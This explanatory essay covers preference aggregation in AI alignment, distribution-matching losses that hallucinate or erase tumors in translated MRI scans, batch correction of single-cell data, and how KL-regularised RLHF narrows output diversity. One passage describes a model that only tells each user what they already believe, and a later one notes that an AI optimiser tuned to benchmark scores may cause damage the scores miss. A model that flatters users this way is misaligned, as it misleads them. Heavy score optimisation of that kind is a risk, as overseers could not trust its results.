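A developer who wants to respect every rater still has to combine their judgments. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that the standard way of fitting a reward model, given unlimited data, ranks answers by how often raters prefer each one to a random alternative. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that favours answers few people mind over answers that divide them.

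Suppose a question has a blunt answer, a bland one and a poor one. 55% of raters rank them in that order, and 45% rank them bland, poor, blunt. The blunt answer beats each of the others 55% of the time. The bland answer beats the blunt one 45% of the time and the poor one every time, an average of 72.5%, so a reward model fitted to the individual comparisons ranks it first. But many developers reduce each comparison to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. The same raters' rankings then put the blunt answer first, because it wins both of its comparisons. Training the language model against either ranking can make it give the top-ranked answer almost every time, even if that answer had only a small lead.

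A model can also reflect disagreement without choosing a side. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three ways to do this. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, a steerable model adopts a particular perspective on request, and a distributional model gives each answer as often as a target population would.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) point out in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that a model could match the distribution of views in a population by agreeing with whoever is talking to it. If 70% of users hold one view and 30% hold another, its answers will split 70 to 30, but no user will encounter a view other than their own. They argue that disagreement has to stay visible within a conversation, and that a model should change its position in response to reasons, not the user's displeasure.

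### Telling disagreement from noise

Some ratings don't reflect any view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM for people who had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One participant said "Hello" to a model and scored its routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The researchers found 44 cases in which such repeated scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 had no preference behind them, 14 reflected preferences that people had made up on the spot, and four were mistakes in doing the task. Only one looked like a genuine preference that hadn't settled. Because they selected these cases for inconsistency, the proportions are weak evidence about ratings in general. But anyone who treats a 50-point gap between two people as a difference in values should first check how much each person's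 repeated scores vary.

Ghafouri and colleagues therefore want developers to test ratings before combining them, by repeating some questions later, rewording them and changing the order of the answers. A view that stays the same across these tests is more likely to be real. But the tests can miss problems with the instructions. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will answer consistently, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values even though it comes from unclear instructions.

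Removing inconsistent raters can also change the verdicts. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Filtering out the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues think this is a sign that noise biases the verdicts towards leniency. They may be right, but someone who rates almost everything at the top of the scale has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may also remove people with moderate views. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

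Stable differences between people are easier to find when raters explain their labels. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines four annotators who judged how one sentence bears on another and gave a reason each time. Agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.31 to 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, and the four used the labels in different proportions. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same dataset to develop a test of whether a task behaves as if it had one right answer or as if people differed systematically. The test can help a developer decide whether to average the labels or model people separately.

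### Preferences that a designer might rule out

A preference can be genuine and stable and still be bad to build into a machine. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that a system that faithfully encoded every group's views on gender roles or outsiders would offer a choice of biases rather than remove bias. They want developers to train models for competence first, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those limits, they welcome variation in language, customs and trade-offs such as economic growth against conservation, where neither side is simply correct, but they would not let a model advise someone that bribery is fine because it is common locally.

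They support this with surveys. Roughly 30% of adults worldwide believe that a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly, and in Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of the people surveyed completely ruled out taking bribes at work. Some of their other evidence is weaker, such as a finding that 68% of Europeans think bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. That is a belief about what is usual, and someone who holds it may well deplore these practices.

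The two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* includes only reasonable answers in its Overton model, and Kirk and colleagues ask whether "legitimate" feedback has limits, since people may want things that harm themselves or others. The camps disagree about whether the limits or the range of views comes first, and about where the limits come from.

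Critics say that the floor is a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part of it is checked against something other than a vote. Accuracy is checked against reality, competence against results, honesty against what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably to everyone. This is a good answer for accuracy, but it is less convincing for the cases that make their argument urgent. They allow variation wherever no external benchmark makes one side correct, and they say that gender roles have no such benchmark. By their own test, many views on gender roles would seem to be permissible variation, which is what they set out to prevent. Evidence of harm can count against physical punishment, but only after somebody has decided that harm to children is the result that matters.

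### The same variation in different tasks

Whether variation is welcome can also depend on the task. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) sorts tasks by their main purpose. If the purpose is factual accuracy, answers that vary in substance are mostly errors. In brainstorming and fiction, users want variety, and a model that keeps returning to the same plot has failed. Fair representation also calls for variety, because a model that always describes the majority leaves everyone else out. For safety, responses should be uniform, since a model shouldn't refuse a dangerous request in one wording and grant it in another.

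Answers to a single request may need to agree in some respects and be free to differ in others. When a user asks how to manage severe chronic pain, Dhingra wants the medical facts and dosage warnings to be the same every time, but the options to range widely over medicines, therapy and other treatments. Similarly, two programs can look quite different as long as both produce the correct result.

A factual question can also have more than one correct answer. The question "Who was president of the United States in 2025?" has two, Joe Biden until 20 January and Donald Trump from then on. Like the two dates for Malaysian independence, these answers fit different readings of the question, so averaging them or voting between them would be a mistake.

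Dhingra's scheme helps a designer notice which demands apply, but it doesn't rank them. The pain example is easy to resolve because uniformity and variety apply to different parts of the answer. They conflict if the question is whether to mention a treatment that has helped some people but has little evidence behind it and carries some risk.

### When variance is evidence of a fault

University grading is a task where variation in standards has almost no place. In spring 2025, one instructor of introductory microeconomics at North Carolina State University gave A's to 17% of students, and another to more than 80%. Morrill (2026), in *Degrading the Grade*, argues that sections of the same course should share a standard when they run in the same term and draw students from the same cohort. At least one of these two instructors must therefore be applying the wrong standard, whatever the right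 one is.

Morrill's model explains how this could happen even if every instructor knew the right standard. Lenient grading brings better teaching evaluations and more students, which some instructors want and others don't. Grading also takes the least effort when nearly everyone gets the same result. Each instructor therefore departs from the standard by their bias toward lenient or harsh grading, divided by their restraint. Restraint is roughly how much they care about grading properly, minus the effort careful grading takes. If the biases are symmetric, the department's average is right even though almost every instructor is wrong, and an administrator who checks only the average will see no problem.

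This is the best case for treating variance as a fault, because the comparison is narrow. Morrill says that if the students differ, "dispersion is not evidence of anything". An online or early-morning section may attract different students, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap between 17% and 80%.

But the gap doesn't show that anyone is shirking. Morrill notes that honest disagreement about the standard would also produce variance. An instructor whose students learned more than usual would also give more A's under the same standard. A rule against unusual grades would treat that instructor the way the coach treated the goalkeeper.

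### A penalty for standing out

Morrill's remedy is to penalize instructors for their distance from the department's average, which an administrator can do without knowing the right standard. A simplified version applies to any large group of raters. Let j be a rater's own judgment, x the rating they give and M the mean of everyone's ratings. The rater chooses x to minimize

m · (x − j)² + r · (x − M)²

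where m is the weight on their own judgment and r the weight on closeness to the group. The two pulls balance when m(x − j) + r(x − M) = 0, so

x = (m·j + r·M) / (m + r)

Averaging this over all the raters shows that M equals the mean of their own judgments, so the penalty doesn't move it. Subtracting M from both sides gives

x − M = ( m / (m + r) ) · (j − M)

Every difference from the mean is multiplied by m/(m + r), and the variance is multiplied by the square of that factor. When the weights m and r are equal, differences halve and the variance falls to a quarter. If half of a department graded like the first microeconomics instructor and half like the second, the two halves' figures of 17% and 80% would become about 33% and 64%.

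The ratings alone don't show whether this is an improvement. Suppose a third of the raters would give 60 if left alone, a third 70 and a third 80. If the right answer is 50 for everybody, all the raters are too high, by 20 points on average. But the same ratings could all be right if each rater is judging something different.

| Weights | Variance of ratings | Mean squared error if 50 is right for all | Mean squared error if each rater is right |
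|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgment only | 66.7 | 466.7 | 0 |
| Equal weights | 16.7 | 416.7 | 16.7 |
| Closeness to the group only | 0 | 400 | 66.7 |

If 50 is the right rating for every rater, the penalty removes the scatter but not the shared error, and at full conformity every rater is wrong by 20 points. If each rater's own rating is right, the penalty creates all of the error. The ratings and the fall in variance are the same in both cases.

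Most real groups are a mixture. Suppose the raters' judgments contain real differences with variance D and independent individual errors with variance E. If k stands for the factor m/(m + r), the penalty leaves a mean squared error of

(1 − k)²·D + k²·E

plus any shared error. This is smallest when k = D/(D + E), which means setting r/m equal to E/D. The best fraction of each difference to remove is therefore the share of the variance that is error, much as the best gain for a drifting process is the share of each disturbance that lasts. If there are no real differences, the best policy is complete conformity, and if there is no individual error, it is no penalty at all.

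Repeated ratings of the kind that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend can help to estimate E, although a consistent misreading of the instructions would still count as a real difference. The weight that minimizes average error can also be bad for a true outlier. In the earlier hospital example, the patients' true blood pressures had a variance of 225 and careless measurement added 64. The formula would pull every reading 22% of the way towards the mean, so a reading 40 units above average would be recorded as 31 above. This lowers the average error but understates how serious the condition is in the patients who most need attention.

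The shape of the penalty also matters, and Morrill warns against punishing even the smallest departure from the average harshly. If that penalty is large enough, instructors with different views will all match the average exactly, and almost any shared standard can then persist, including an A for every student. Morrill suggests tolerating departures within a band around the average. Like the dead band in process control, this protects small differences, but it doesn't help a goalkeeper or teacher who is far from the norm for a good reason.

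### What a designer must specify, and who decides

A designer who wants an AI to reduce deviation has to specify which cases to compare. A goalkeeper looks abnormal beside ten outfield players, and two sections of one course are more comparable than two different courses. The designer also has to specify what result would count as harm, which differences are unacceptable however many people favour them, how to combine conflicting judgments, and how much of the remaining variation is likely to be error. For the village hall, this means treating crowds as part of the hall's purpose and a leaking roof as a fault, then deciding what to do about loud parties. The designer can't decide that last question from attendance records, because partygoers and neighbours want different things.

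In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats this as a matter of governance. LaCroix argues that asking whether a system is aligned makes little sense without also asking for whom, how closely and with what downsides. The companies that build a system and the people it affects may have different interests, and those affected often have the least power to correct it. In predictive policing, LaCroix's example, biased arrest records shape the system, and the communities it targets have little opportunity to change it.

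Choosing a panel of raters partly decides whose preferences count. Kirk and colleagues used their US data to simulate different panels picking a favourite model, then measured how well that model suited everyone else. Panels of 100 white participants tended to choose models that suited the whole population better than those chosen by representative panels of the same size, but non-white participants were worse off. A designer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white panel.

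Kazeev and Phan are right that human ratings alone don't make training on aggregated preferences democratic, since the result reflects whoever the developer paid to rate. They propose that developers publish the floor in numbered versions, with reasons, and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling and also record the dissenting opinions. These proposals are compatible. A system often has to act on one answer, and the people it affects have a stronger claim to set its limits than the developer alone. Those people can reopen a decision later only if the individual ratings and the reasons for them have been kept, because averaging removes the dissenting views from the objective.

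## What matching a distribution does to individual cases

Distribution matching penalized the village hall's agent for locking the doors, but the penalty depends only on how many days are busy. If the agent turned the choir away on Tuesday and brought in a crowd of strangers on Wednesday, the split between quiet and busy days would still be 70 to 30, and the divergence would still be zero.

Matching only the overall distribution is often harmless. A designer who wants extra images for training a classifier, or more varied answers from a language model, mostly needs the right mix of outputs, and no output has to correspond to a particular input. Errors in individual outputs become serious when each output represents one patient or one cell and somebody will act on it.

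### How a model learns to match a distribution

MRI scanners can image the same slice of brain in several ways, and doctors may want a type of image that nobody took. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) studies models that turn one type, Flair, into another, T1. Many such models learn by adversarial training, which *Data Synthesis and Adversarial Networks* (Osuala, Kushibar and colleagues, 2022) reviews. In this method, a neural network called the generator produces images, and a competing network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones.

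In translation, the generator f takes a source scan a and produces f(a). The discriminator gives every image a probability D that it is a real member of the target set. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The discriminator adjusts itself to raise the average of log D(b) over real target scans b, plus the average of log(1 − D(f(a))) over translated ones.
2. The generator adjusts itself to lower the average of −log D(f(a)).

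Neither step compares a translated scan with the patient it came from. Suppose half of the source scans show tumors but only a tenth of the target scans do, and the generator already makes perfectly realistic images without changing what they show. The discriminator can then tell real images from translated ones only by whether they show a tumor. If it receives equal numbers of each, its best estimate of the probability that an image is real is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, for a tumor image and 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64, for a healthy one. The generator's loss is therefore 1.79 on each tumor image and 0.44 on each healthy one, so it can lower its loss by removing tumors. This incentive disappears when a tenth of its outputs show a tumor, because the discriminator's best estimate is then 0.5 for every image.

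CycleGAN, a popular translation model, adds a safeguard called cycle consistency. It trains a second generator, g, to translate back from T1 to Flair, and penalizes the difference between the original scan and the one that returns:

cycle loss = | g(f(a)) − a |

Cohen and colleagues point out that g can restore a tumor that f erased, because f can encode the information g needs elsewhere in the image. The penalty also allows consistent mistakes. If f made every tumor scan look healthy and every healthy scan look diseased, and g reversed this, g would recover every original scan even though every translated image was wrong.

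### Tumors that appear and disappear

Cohen and colleagues tested how much the target set matters using 1,700 slices from a public set of synthetic brain scans, half of them with tumors. They built training sets from 1,400 of the slices and tested on the other 300, 53% of which had tumors. They had both the Flair and the T1 version of each slice, so they could compare every translation with the correct answer.

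The researchers trained models with three different losses. CycleGAN learned from separate collections of Flair and T1 scans. A conditional GAN used a discriminator that compared each source scan with its T1 version to check whether the two matched. The third model had no discriminator and minimized the L1 loss, the average difference between each pixel of its output and the same pixel of the true T1 scan. For each loss, they trained 11 models, raising the share of T1 training scans with tumors from 0% to 100%. A small neural network, standing in for a doctor, classified each of the 300 test scans as showing a tumor or not after translation by each of the 33 models.

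With CycleGAN, more scans were judged to have tumors when more of the target set had them. The model erased tumors from patients' scans when the target set had none, and added tumors to healthy brains when every target scan had one. With the conditional GAN, the share of scans judged to have tumors varied less, but the pixel errors changed with the share of tumors in the target set, and in the published examples the tumors it produced were larger when that share was higher.

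The L1 model was the least affected. It failed clearly only when it was trained on scans without tumors and then had to translate scans with them. A model trained only on scans with tumors could still translate healthy ones, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to the healthy tissue around each tumor.

The judging network was right only 80% of the time. If its mistakes were spread evenly, it would find tumors in about a fifth of the scans in a set that had none, so its classification of any one scan is weak evidence. But random mistakes wouldn't explain a rise in detected tumors that follows the target share across 11 models. The network's classifications also missed some of the damage, because in some examples they were correct for all 33 models even though the tumor visibly shrank or grew.

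The experiment is less useful for comparing the losses. Tumor images always made up 50% of CycleGAN's Flair set, while their share of its T1 set varied. The other models trained on paired images, so the share was always the same in both sets. CycleGAN's poor results therefore reflect both its loss and this mismatch. The conditional GAN and the L1 model can be compared more fairly, and the L1 model did better.

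Cohen and colleagues call their opening illustration a caricature, and few hospitals would knowingly assemble a target set without tumors. But Osuala and colleagues list imbalance between healthy and diseased subjects among the main difficulties of cancer imaging, so milder mismatches are likely. Cohen and colleagues advise doctors against interpreting translated images directly without tools to verify them, but they don't object to using the images as extra training data.

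### How many cases have to change

If the shares differ, any translator that matches the target exactly has to change some cases, whatever its design. Let pₖ be the share of inputs in category k and qₖ the share of that category in the target set. After exact matching, a share qₖ of the outputs belongs to category k. The cases that started in the category and stayed there can't exceed either pₖ or qₖ, so

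share that keep their category ≤ the sum, over all categories, of min(pₖ, qₖ)

and therefore

share that change category ≥ ½ · the sum, over all categories, of | pₖ − qₖ |

The right-hand side of the second formula is the total variation distance between the two sets of shares. If 50 of 100 source scans show tumors but only 10% of the target scans do, at most 10 tumor scans and all 50 healthy ones can keep their category, so at least 40 scans must change. Looser matching reduces this minimum only gradually. If the output shares may differ from the target shares by a total variation distance of 0.05, at least 35 scans must still change.

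When a category is rare, the minimum share of cases that must change can look reassuringly small. If a type of tumor appears in 2% of the source scans and none of the target scans, only that 2% has to change, but it includes every patient with that tumor.

Equal shares of tumor scans don't guarantee accurate translation either. If both sets had 50% tumors, a translator could match the target distribution without any errors. But it could match it equally well by turning every tumor scan into a healthy one and every healthy scan into a tumor scan, getting all 100 wrong.

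### A related limit for classifiers

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved a similar result about prediction in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019). In domain adaptation, developers have labeled examples from one source but want a classifier that works on unlabeled examples from another. A common method converts both sets into features with the same distribution, so that a discriminator can't tell the sets apart, and trains a classifier on the labeled features. Developers hope the classifier will also work on the unlabeled set.

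The paper gives a counterexample on a number line. The source numbers lie between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are positive cases. The target numbers lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. A classifier that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 as positive is correct on both sets.

Adding 1 to every source number and subtracting 1 from every target number makes both sets fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so they match perfectly. But 0.8 is now a positive case if it came from the source and a negative one if it came from the target, so any classifier is wrong about one of them. The same is true of every other number in the range. A classifier's error rates on the source and the target therefore add up to 100%, even though the two sets have equal shares of positive cases.

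For sets whose shares differ, Zhao and colleagues proved that

source error + target error ≥ ½ · (d_labels − d_features)²

where d_labels is the distance between the label shares of the two sets and d_features is the distance between their features. The bound applies when d_labels is at least as large as d_features. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which come from a symmetric version of the KL divergence. With 50% tumors in one set, 10% in the other and perfectly matched features, d_labels is 0.38 and the two error rates must add up to at least 7%.

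A more direct argument gives a much higher figure in this case. If the features match, the classifier predicts tumors at the same rate t in both sets. Its error rate is at least |0.5 − t| on one set and |0.1 − t| on the other, and these add up to at least 40% for any t. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest. In the number-line example, their bound is zero, although the two error rates actually add up to 100%.

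They also tested a standard adversarial method on three collections of digit images, each with different proportions of the digits. In four tests, accuracy on the target set rose quickly and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the labeled set kept improving. This fits the bound, but features lining up wrongly, as they did on the number line, could also have caused it. A follow-up, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), recommends matching the features within each class instead of overall.

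### When laboratories differ and so do the cells

Biologists face this problem when they combine data from single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. Laboratories use different equipment and methods, so two cells of the same type can look different in the data. Biologists call these technical differences batch effects and use software to remove them. But batches often also contain different mixtures of cell types, and software that makes the batches look alike can remove this biological difference too.

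*Integrating single-cell RNA-seq datasets with substantial batch effects* (Hrovatin, Moinfar et al., 2025) combined data from mouse and human pancreases. When a cell type is scarce in one species, a model has to mix it with a different type from the other species to make the two species indistinguishable to a discriminator. As the researchers strengthened the adversarial training, acinar cells, which make digestive enzymes, increasingly mixed with immune cells. At the extreme, beta cells, which make insulin, mixed with them too. A basic model without a discriminator kept these types apart.

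Another common approach is to strengthen a penalty that draws all the cells towards a single bell curve. Hrovatin and colleagues found that this removed biological and technical differences alike. The batches appeared better mixed only because the penalty had shrunk some of the model's dimensions almost to zero, and the improvement disappeared when the dimensions were rescaled.

Their own method uses cycle consistency, as CycleGAN did when it failed with tumors, but in place of a discriminator rather than alongside one. The model produces a version of each cell as it would appear in the other species, and the penalty compares the cell only with that counterpart. The two populations don't have to match as a whole, so a cell type that is common in one species can remain separate. The method mixed fewer cell types than a leading adversarial method, though it still confused some similar ones,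 such as two kinds of immune cell.

### Correcting differences that aren't there

Software can also damage data that needed no correction. In *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses*, Antonsson and Melsted (2025) randomly divided the cells in existing datasets into two fake batches and ran eight popular methods on them, repeating this 25 times for each dataset. Since there was no batch effect to remove, any substantial change was an artifact. As in the funnel experiment, the software adjusts for chance differences as though they had a cause.

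In one set of human blood cells, 179 genes differed significantly in activity between two types of immune cell. After correction with either MNN or Seurat, more than 800 did. A biologist could have spent months following up differences the software had created. On two other datasets, only ComBat and Harmony consistently changed cell groupings less than discarding half the readings from one batch would have. Antonsson and Melsted recommend only Harmony.

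Their test is a good check for tampering, but software that does nothing would pass it perfectly. Overcorrection scores have a similar weakness. The developers of scCobra, another integration method, compared it with other programs, and one called Scanorama had the lowest overcorrection score, 0.012 against scCobra's 0.043. But *scCobra allows contrastive cell embedding learning with domain adaptation* reports that Scanorama also failed to bring together cells of the same type.

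Other researchers test directly for lost biology:

- *Learning interpretable cellular and gene signature embeddings from single-cell transcriptomic data* removes beta cells from every batch but one and checks whether software then merges the remaining beta cells with other types. The total variation argument predicts this kind of damage.
- Somekh, Shen-Orr and Kohane (2019), in *Batch correction evaluation framework using a-priori gene-gene associations*, look at pairs of genes that thousands of unrelated experiments have linked, and compare these known links with how the genes vary together after correction.
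- Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-informed evaluation of batch correction for single-cell omics data with overcorrection awareness*, developed a test called RBET because they found no simple measure that was sensitive to overcorrection. In simulations and six real examples, Hu and colleagues found that other measures could give misleading results.

### Scores that reward both mixing and preservation

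A natural response is to score both goals. The Open Problems benchmark, which McCarter (2026) uses in *Confounder-Aware Feature Correction for Single-Cell Batch Integration*, has thirteen measures. Five reward mixing between batches and eight reward preserving biology. One of each kind looks at a cell's nearest neighbors, which should come from many batches but belong to the same cell type. The benchmark averages each group and combines them:

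overall score = 0.6 × preservation + 0.4 × mixing

The formula lets a very good result on one goal offset a very bad result on the other. *A benchmark of batch-effect correction methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* instead combines several of its measures with an F1 score, a harmonic mean that is low whenever either part is low. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Result | Preservation | Mixing | Weighted score | Harmonic mean |
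|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches left almost untouched | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Nearly all cells merged | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Compromise | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The weighted score ranks leaving the batches almost untouched slightly above the compromise, while the harmonic mean ranks the compromise far higher. Results from real benchmarks also conflict. In *A Systematic Overview of Single-Cell Transcriptomics Databases, their Use cases, and Limitations*, Gondal, Shah and colleagues (2024) note that one benchmark ranked the programs LIGER and Seurat 3 among the best, while another found that both favored removing batch effects over preserving biology.

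The overall score only partly protects rare cells. Two of its eight preservation measures concern cell types that occur in few batches. If both fell from 1 to 0 and nothing else changed, the score would drop by only 0.15. A cell type that nobody had labeled could disappear without affecting those two measures.

### Matching within each cell type

McCarter's method, ConDo, builds protection for legitimate variation into the correction. It looks for one adjustment that makes cells of each type match across batches, without making the batches match overall.

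In an example with one gene, half of the cells in the first batch are type A, with a reading of 2, and half are type B, with a reading of 8. The second laboratory's equipment adds 1 to every reading, and 90% of its cells are type A. The average is 5 in the first batch and 3.6 in the second. To match the averages, software would add 1.4 to the second batch, so its type A cells would read 4.4 instead of the correct 2, increasing their error from 1 to 2.4. Comparing cells of the same type across the two batches shows that the software should subtract 1.

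ConDo adjusts the gene readings by multiplying them by a matrix and adding a constant to each result. When choosing the matrix and constants, it weights each cell type by the product of its shares in the two batches. A type missing from one batch therefore doesn't affect the choice, but ConDo applies the adjustment to every cell. To combine many batches, it adds them one at a time to a growing pool, and it adds a batch only if it shares a cell type with the pool.

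McCarter tested two versions of ConDo on six collections of 39,000 to 483,000 cells each. On five of the six, the better version beat every other method that returns corrected gene readings. Most of ConDo's advantage came from higher preservation scores. On data from the mouse hypothalamus, for example, it scored 0.75 for preservation and 0.66 for mixing, while ComBat scored 0.52 and 0.75.

Choosing the better version after seeing the scores inflates ConDo's results, but the more flexible version alone would still have scored best on four of the six collections. ConDo has a bigger advantage in using cell-type labels, which many of the preservation measures depend on and most of its rivals don't use. The fairest comparison is with scANVI, which also uses the labels. ConDo did better than scANVI on four collections and worse on two.

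Labels are expensive, so McCarter also hid up to 75% of them. When ConDo used only the labeled cells for fitting, its score stayed within about 4% of the original. This is encouraging, but a wrong label is more dangerous than a missing one because it would make the software match cells that really differ.

### An AI system that optimizes the score

In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) apply a strong optimizer, ERA, to a two-sided score. In ERA, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score, and a search algorithm selects which versions to develop further. For batch integration, the researchers optimized the programs on a separate dataset, then tested them on the six datasets in the Open Problems benchmark, which together contain about 1.75 million cells.

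Of the 87 methods ERA produced, 40 beat every method on the published leaderboard. The best scored 14% higher than ComBat, the leading published method. It used ComBat to remove broad differences between batches, then linked each cell to its nearest neighbors in every batch, as the program BBKNN does.

If the score had rewarded only mixing, ERA could have done well by merging all the cells. The results on new datasets are good evidence that optimizing a two-sided score can improve real software. But the final test used the same benchmark measures that guided the search, so it couldn't reveal damage those measures miss. Antonsson and Melsted used fake batches to detect artifacts from both ComBat and BBKNN. The benchmark has no such test, and it would be worth running one on software that an AI has optimized this heavily.

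### What each remedy needs

Matching within categories protects only the categories someone has identified. *Unified MRI Brain Image Translation via Hierarchical Tumor Structure Comparison* (2026) takes a similar approach to brain scans, adding information about the structure of the tumor region to an adversarial model. Other software also outlined tumors better when it used the model's images. This is a sensible fix for known tumors, but it offers less assurance about a disease the designers didn't consider.

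Researchers also disagree about how flexible a correction should be. In *MoDaH achieves rate optimal batch correction*, Cao and Ma (2025) estimate a separate batch effect for each group of cells. They prove that their method approaches the lowest possible error as the data grow, which they believe is the first theoretical guarantee for batch correction. The proof assumes that every group appears in every batch in comparable numbers, so it doesn't cover the cases where overcorrection is most likely.

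McCarter objects to correcting each cell type separately because this overfits rare types, and thinks biologists shouldn't combine batches if batch effects differ by cell type. A single correction at least adjusts a cell type that is missing from one batch, based on other cells. But biologists can't check from the data whether that adjustment is right, because one batch has no cells of that type.

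Paired data avoid much of this uncertainty, because training can compare the model's output with the correct image for the same patient. But they cost more to collect, and a loss averaged over pixels gives small features little weight. A tumor that covers 1% of an image can account for at most 1% of the largest possible error. Pairs also can't help with features that none of them contain, as happened when the L1 model was trained without tumors.

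In that situation, the best option may be to produce nothing. ConDo doesn't fit a correction between batches that share no cell type. An image translator could similarly produce no image when a scan shows something outside its training data, if it could reliably detect such scans. The doctor could then order a real T1 image, which they would have little reason to do after receiving a convincing image of a healthy brain.

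## Why preference training narrows a model's answers, and what widens them

If somebody asks a language model ten times what event to hold in the village hall, it may suggest a quiz night nine times. A barn dance or a repair café might do just as well. None of these answers is wrong, unlike a brain scan that omits a tumor. But if a thousand villages consult the same model, most will end up holding a quiz night.

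*Sample What You Say* (2026) reviews evidence that post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, makes a model's outputs less diverse. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, which rewards answers based on a model of raters' preferences or an automatic check. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, which then serves as the norm. The penalty often fails to protect variety, even though the reference model's answers are fairly varied.

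### Counting different answers

*NoveltyBench* (2025) measures how many different answers a model gives to the same prompt. Every prompt allows many good answers, and a trained classifier groups equivalent answers together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 different answers per prompt and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

A model could raise this count by giving bad answers, so the benchmark also has a utility score, which *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes. Each answer gets a quality mark from 1 to 10, or zero if it repeats an earlier idea. The score is the weighted average of these marks, with each answer given 0.8 times the weight of the one before. A model that suggested a quiz three times, with a quality of 8 each time, would score 8/(1 + 0.8 + 0.64), or 3.3. Three different ideas with qualities of 8, 6 and 6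 would score 6.8.

Other measures compare the word sequences in the answers or how far apart the answers are in meaning. One measure can rise while another falls, so a claim that training narrowed a model depends partly on which measure the researchers used.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y, ref(y) the reference model's probability, and R(y) the reward. Training tries to maximize

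objective = average of R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ ref)

where the average is over the trained model's answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best possible π, define a new distribution

G(y) = ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β · log(G(y)/ref(y)) + β · log Z. When this replaces R(y) in the objective, the ref terms cancel:

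objective = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ G)

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals G, so G is the optimum. Reinforcement learning with this penalty is therefore a form of distribution matching, with G rather than the reference model as the target.

Z also cancels when we compare two answers:

G(y₁)/G(y₂) = ( ref(y₁)/ref(y₂) ) · exp( (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β )

Suppose the reference model suggests a quiz and a barn dance equally often, and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. With β at 0.05, the optimal model suggests the quiz exp(2), or about 7, times as often as the barn dance. With β at 0.01, the ratio is exp(10), or about 22,000. At 0.001, which *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes as a common setting, the ratio exceeds 10⁴³.

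Under the standard model of how raters choose, a reward gap of 0.1 means that 52.5% of them prefer the quiz. Noise in the ratings could easily produce a gap that small. Yet at a β of 0.05, the quiz makes up 88% of the answers.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every answer a probability above zero if the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but a probability above zero offers little protection against mode collapse when it amounts to one barn dance in 22,000 answers.

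If two answers get the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and their odds stay the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model's answer is a quiz 60% of the time, a repair café 2% of the time and an unusable idea otherwise, and both good ideas get a reward of 1. Training can remove the unusable ideas, which raises the café's share to about 3%, but the quiz is still 30 times as likely, whatever the value of β. Rewards for mathematics often work this way, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so training doesn't make rare correct solutions more likely relative to common ones.

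A higher reward can make up for a lower reference probability, but only one value of β balances the two exactly. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and a rarer one had 1.0 and −5.95. The two should be equally likely when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132, and the trained policy's preference did switch somewhere between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. A pair with different rewards and probabilities would generally need a different β, so a developer can't balance every pair by tuning β.

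### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) studied how preference training affects minority opinions in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and the model maximizes only reward, it gives that answer every time. They call the near-total loss of the minority preference "preference collapse".

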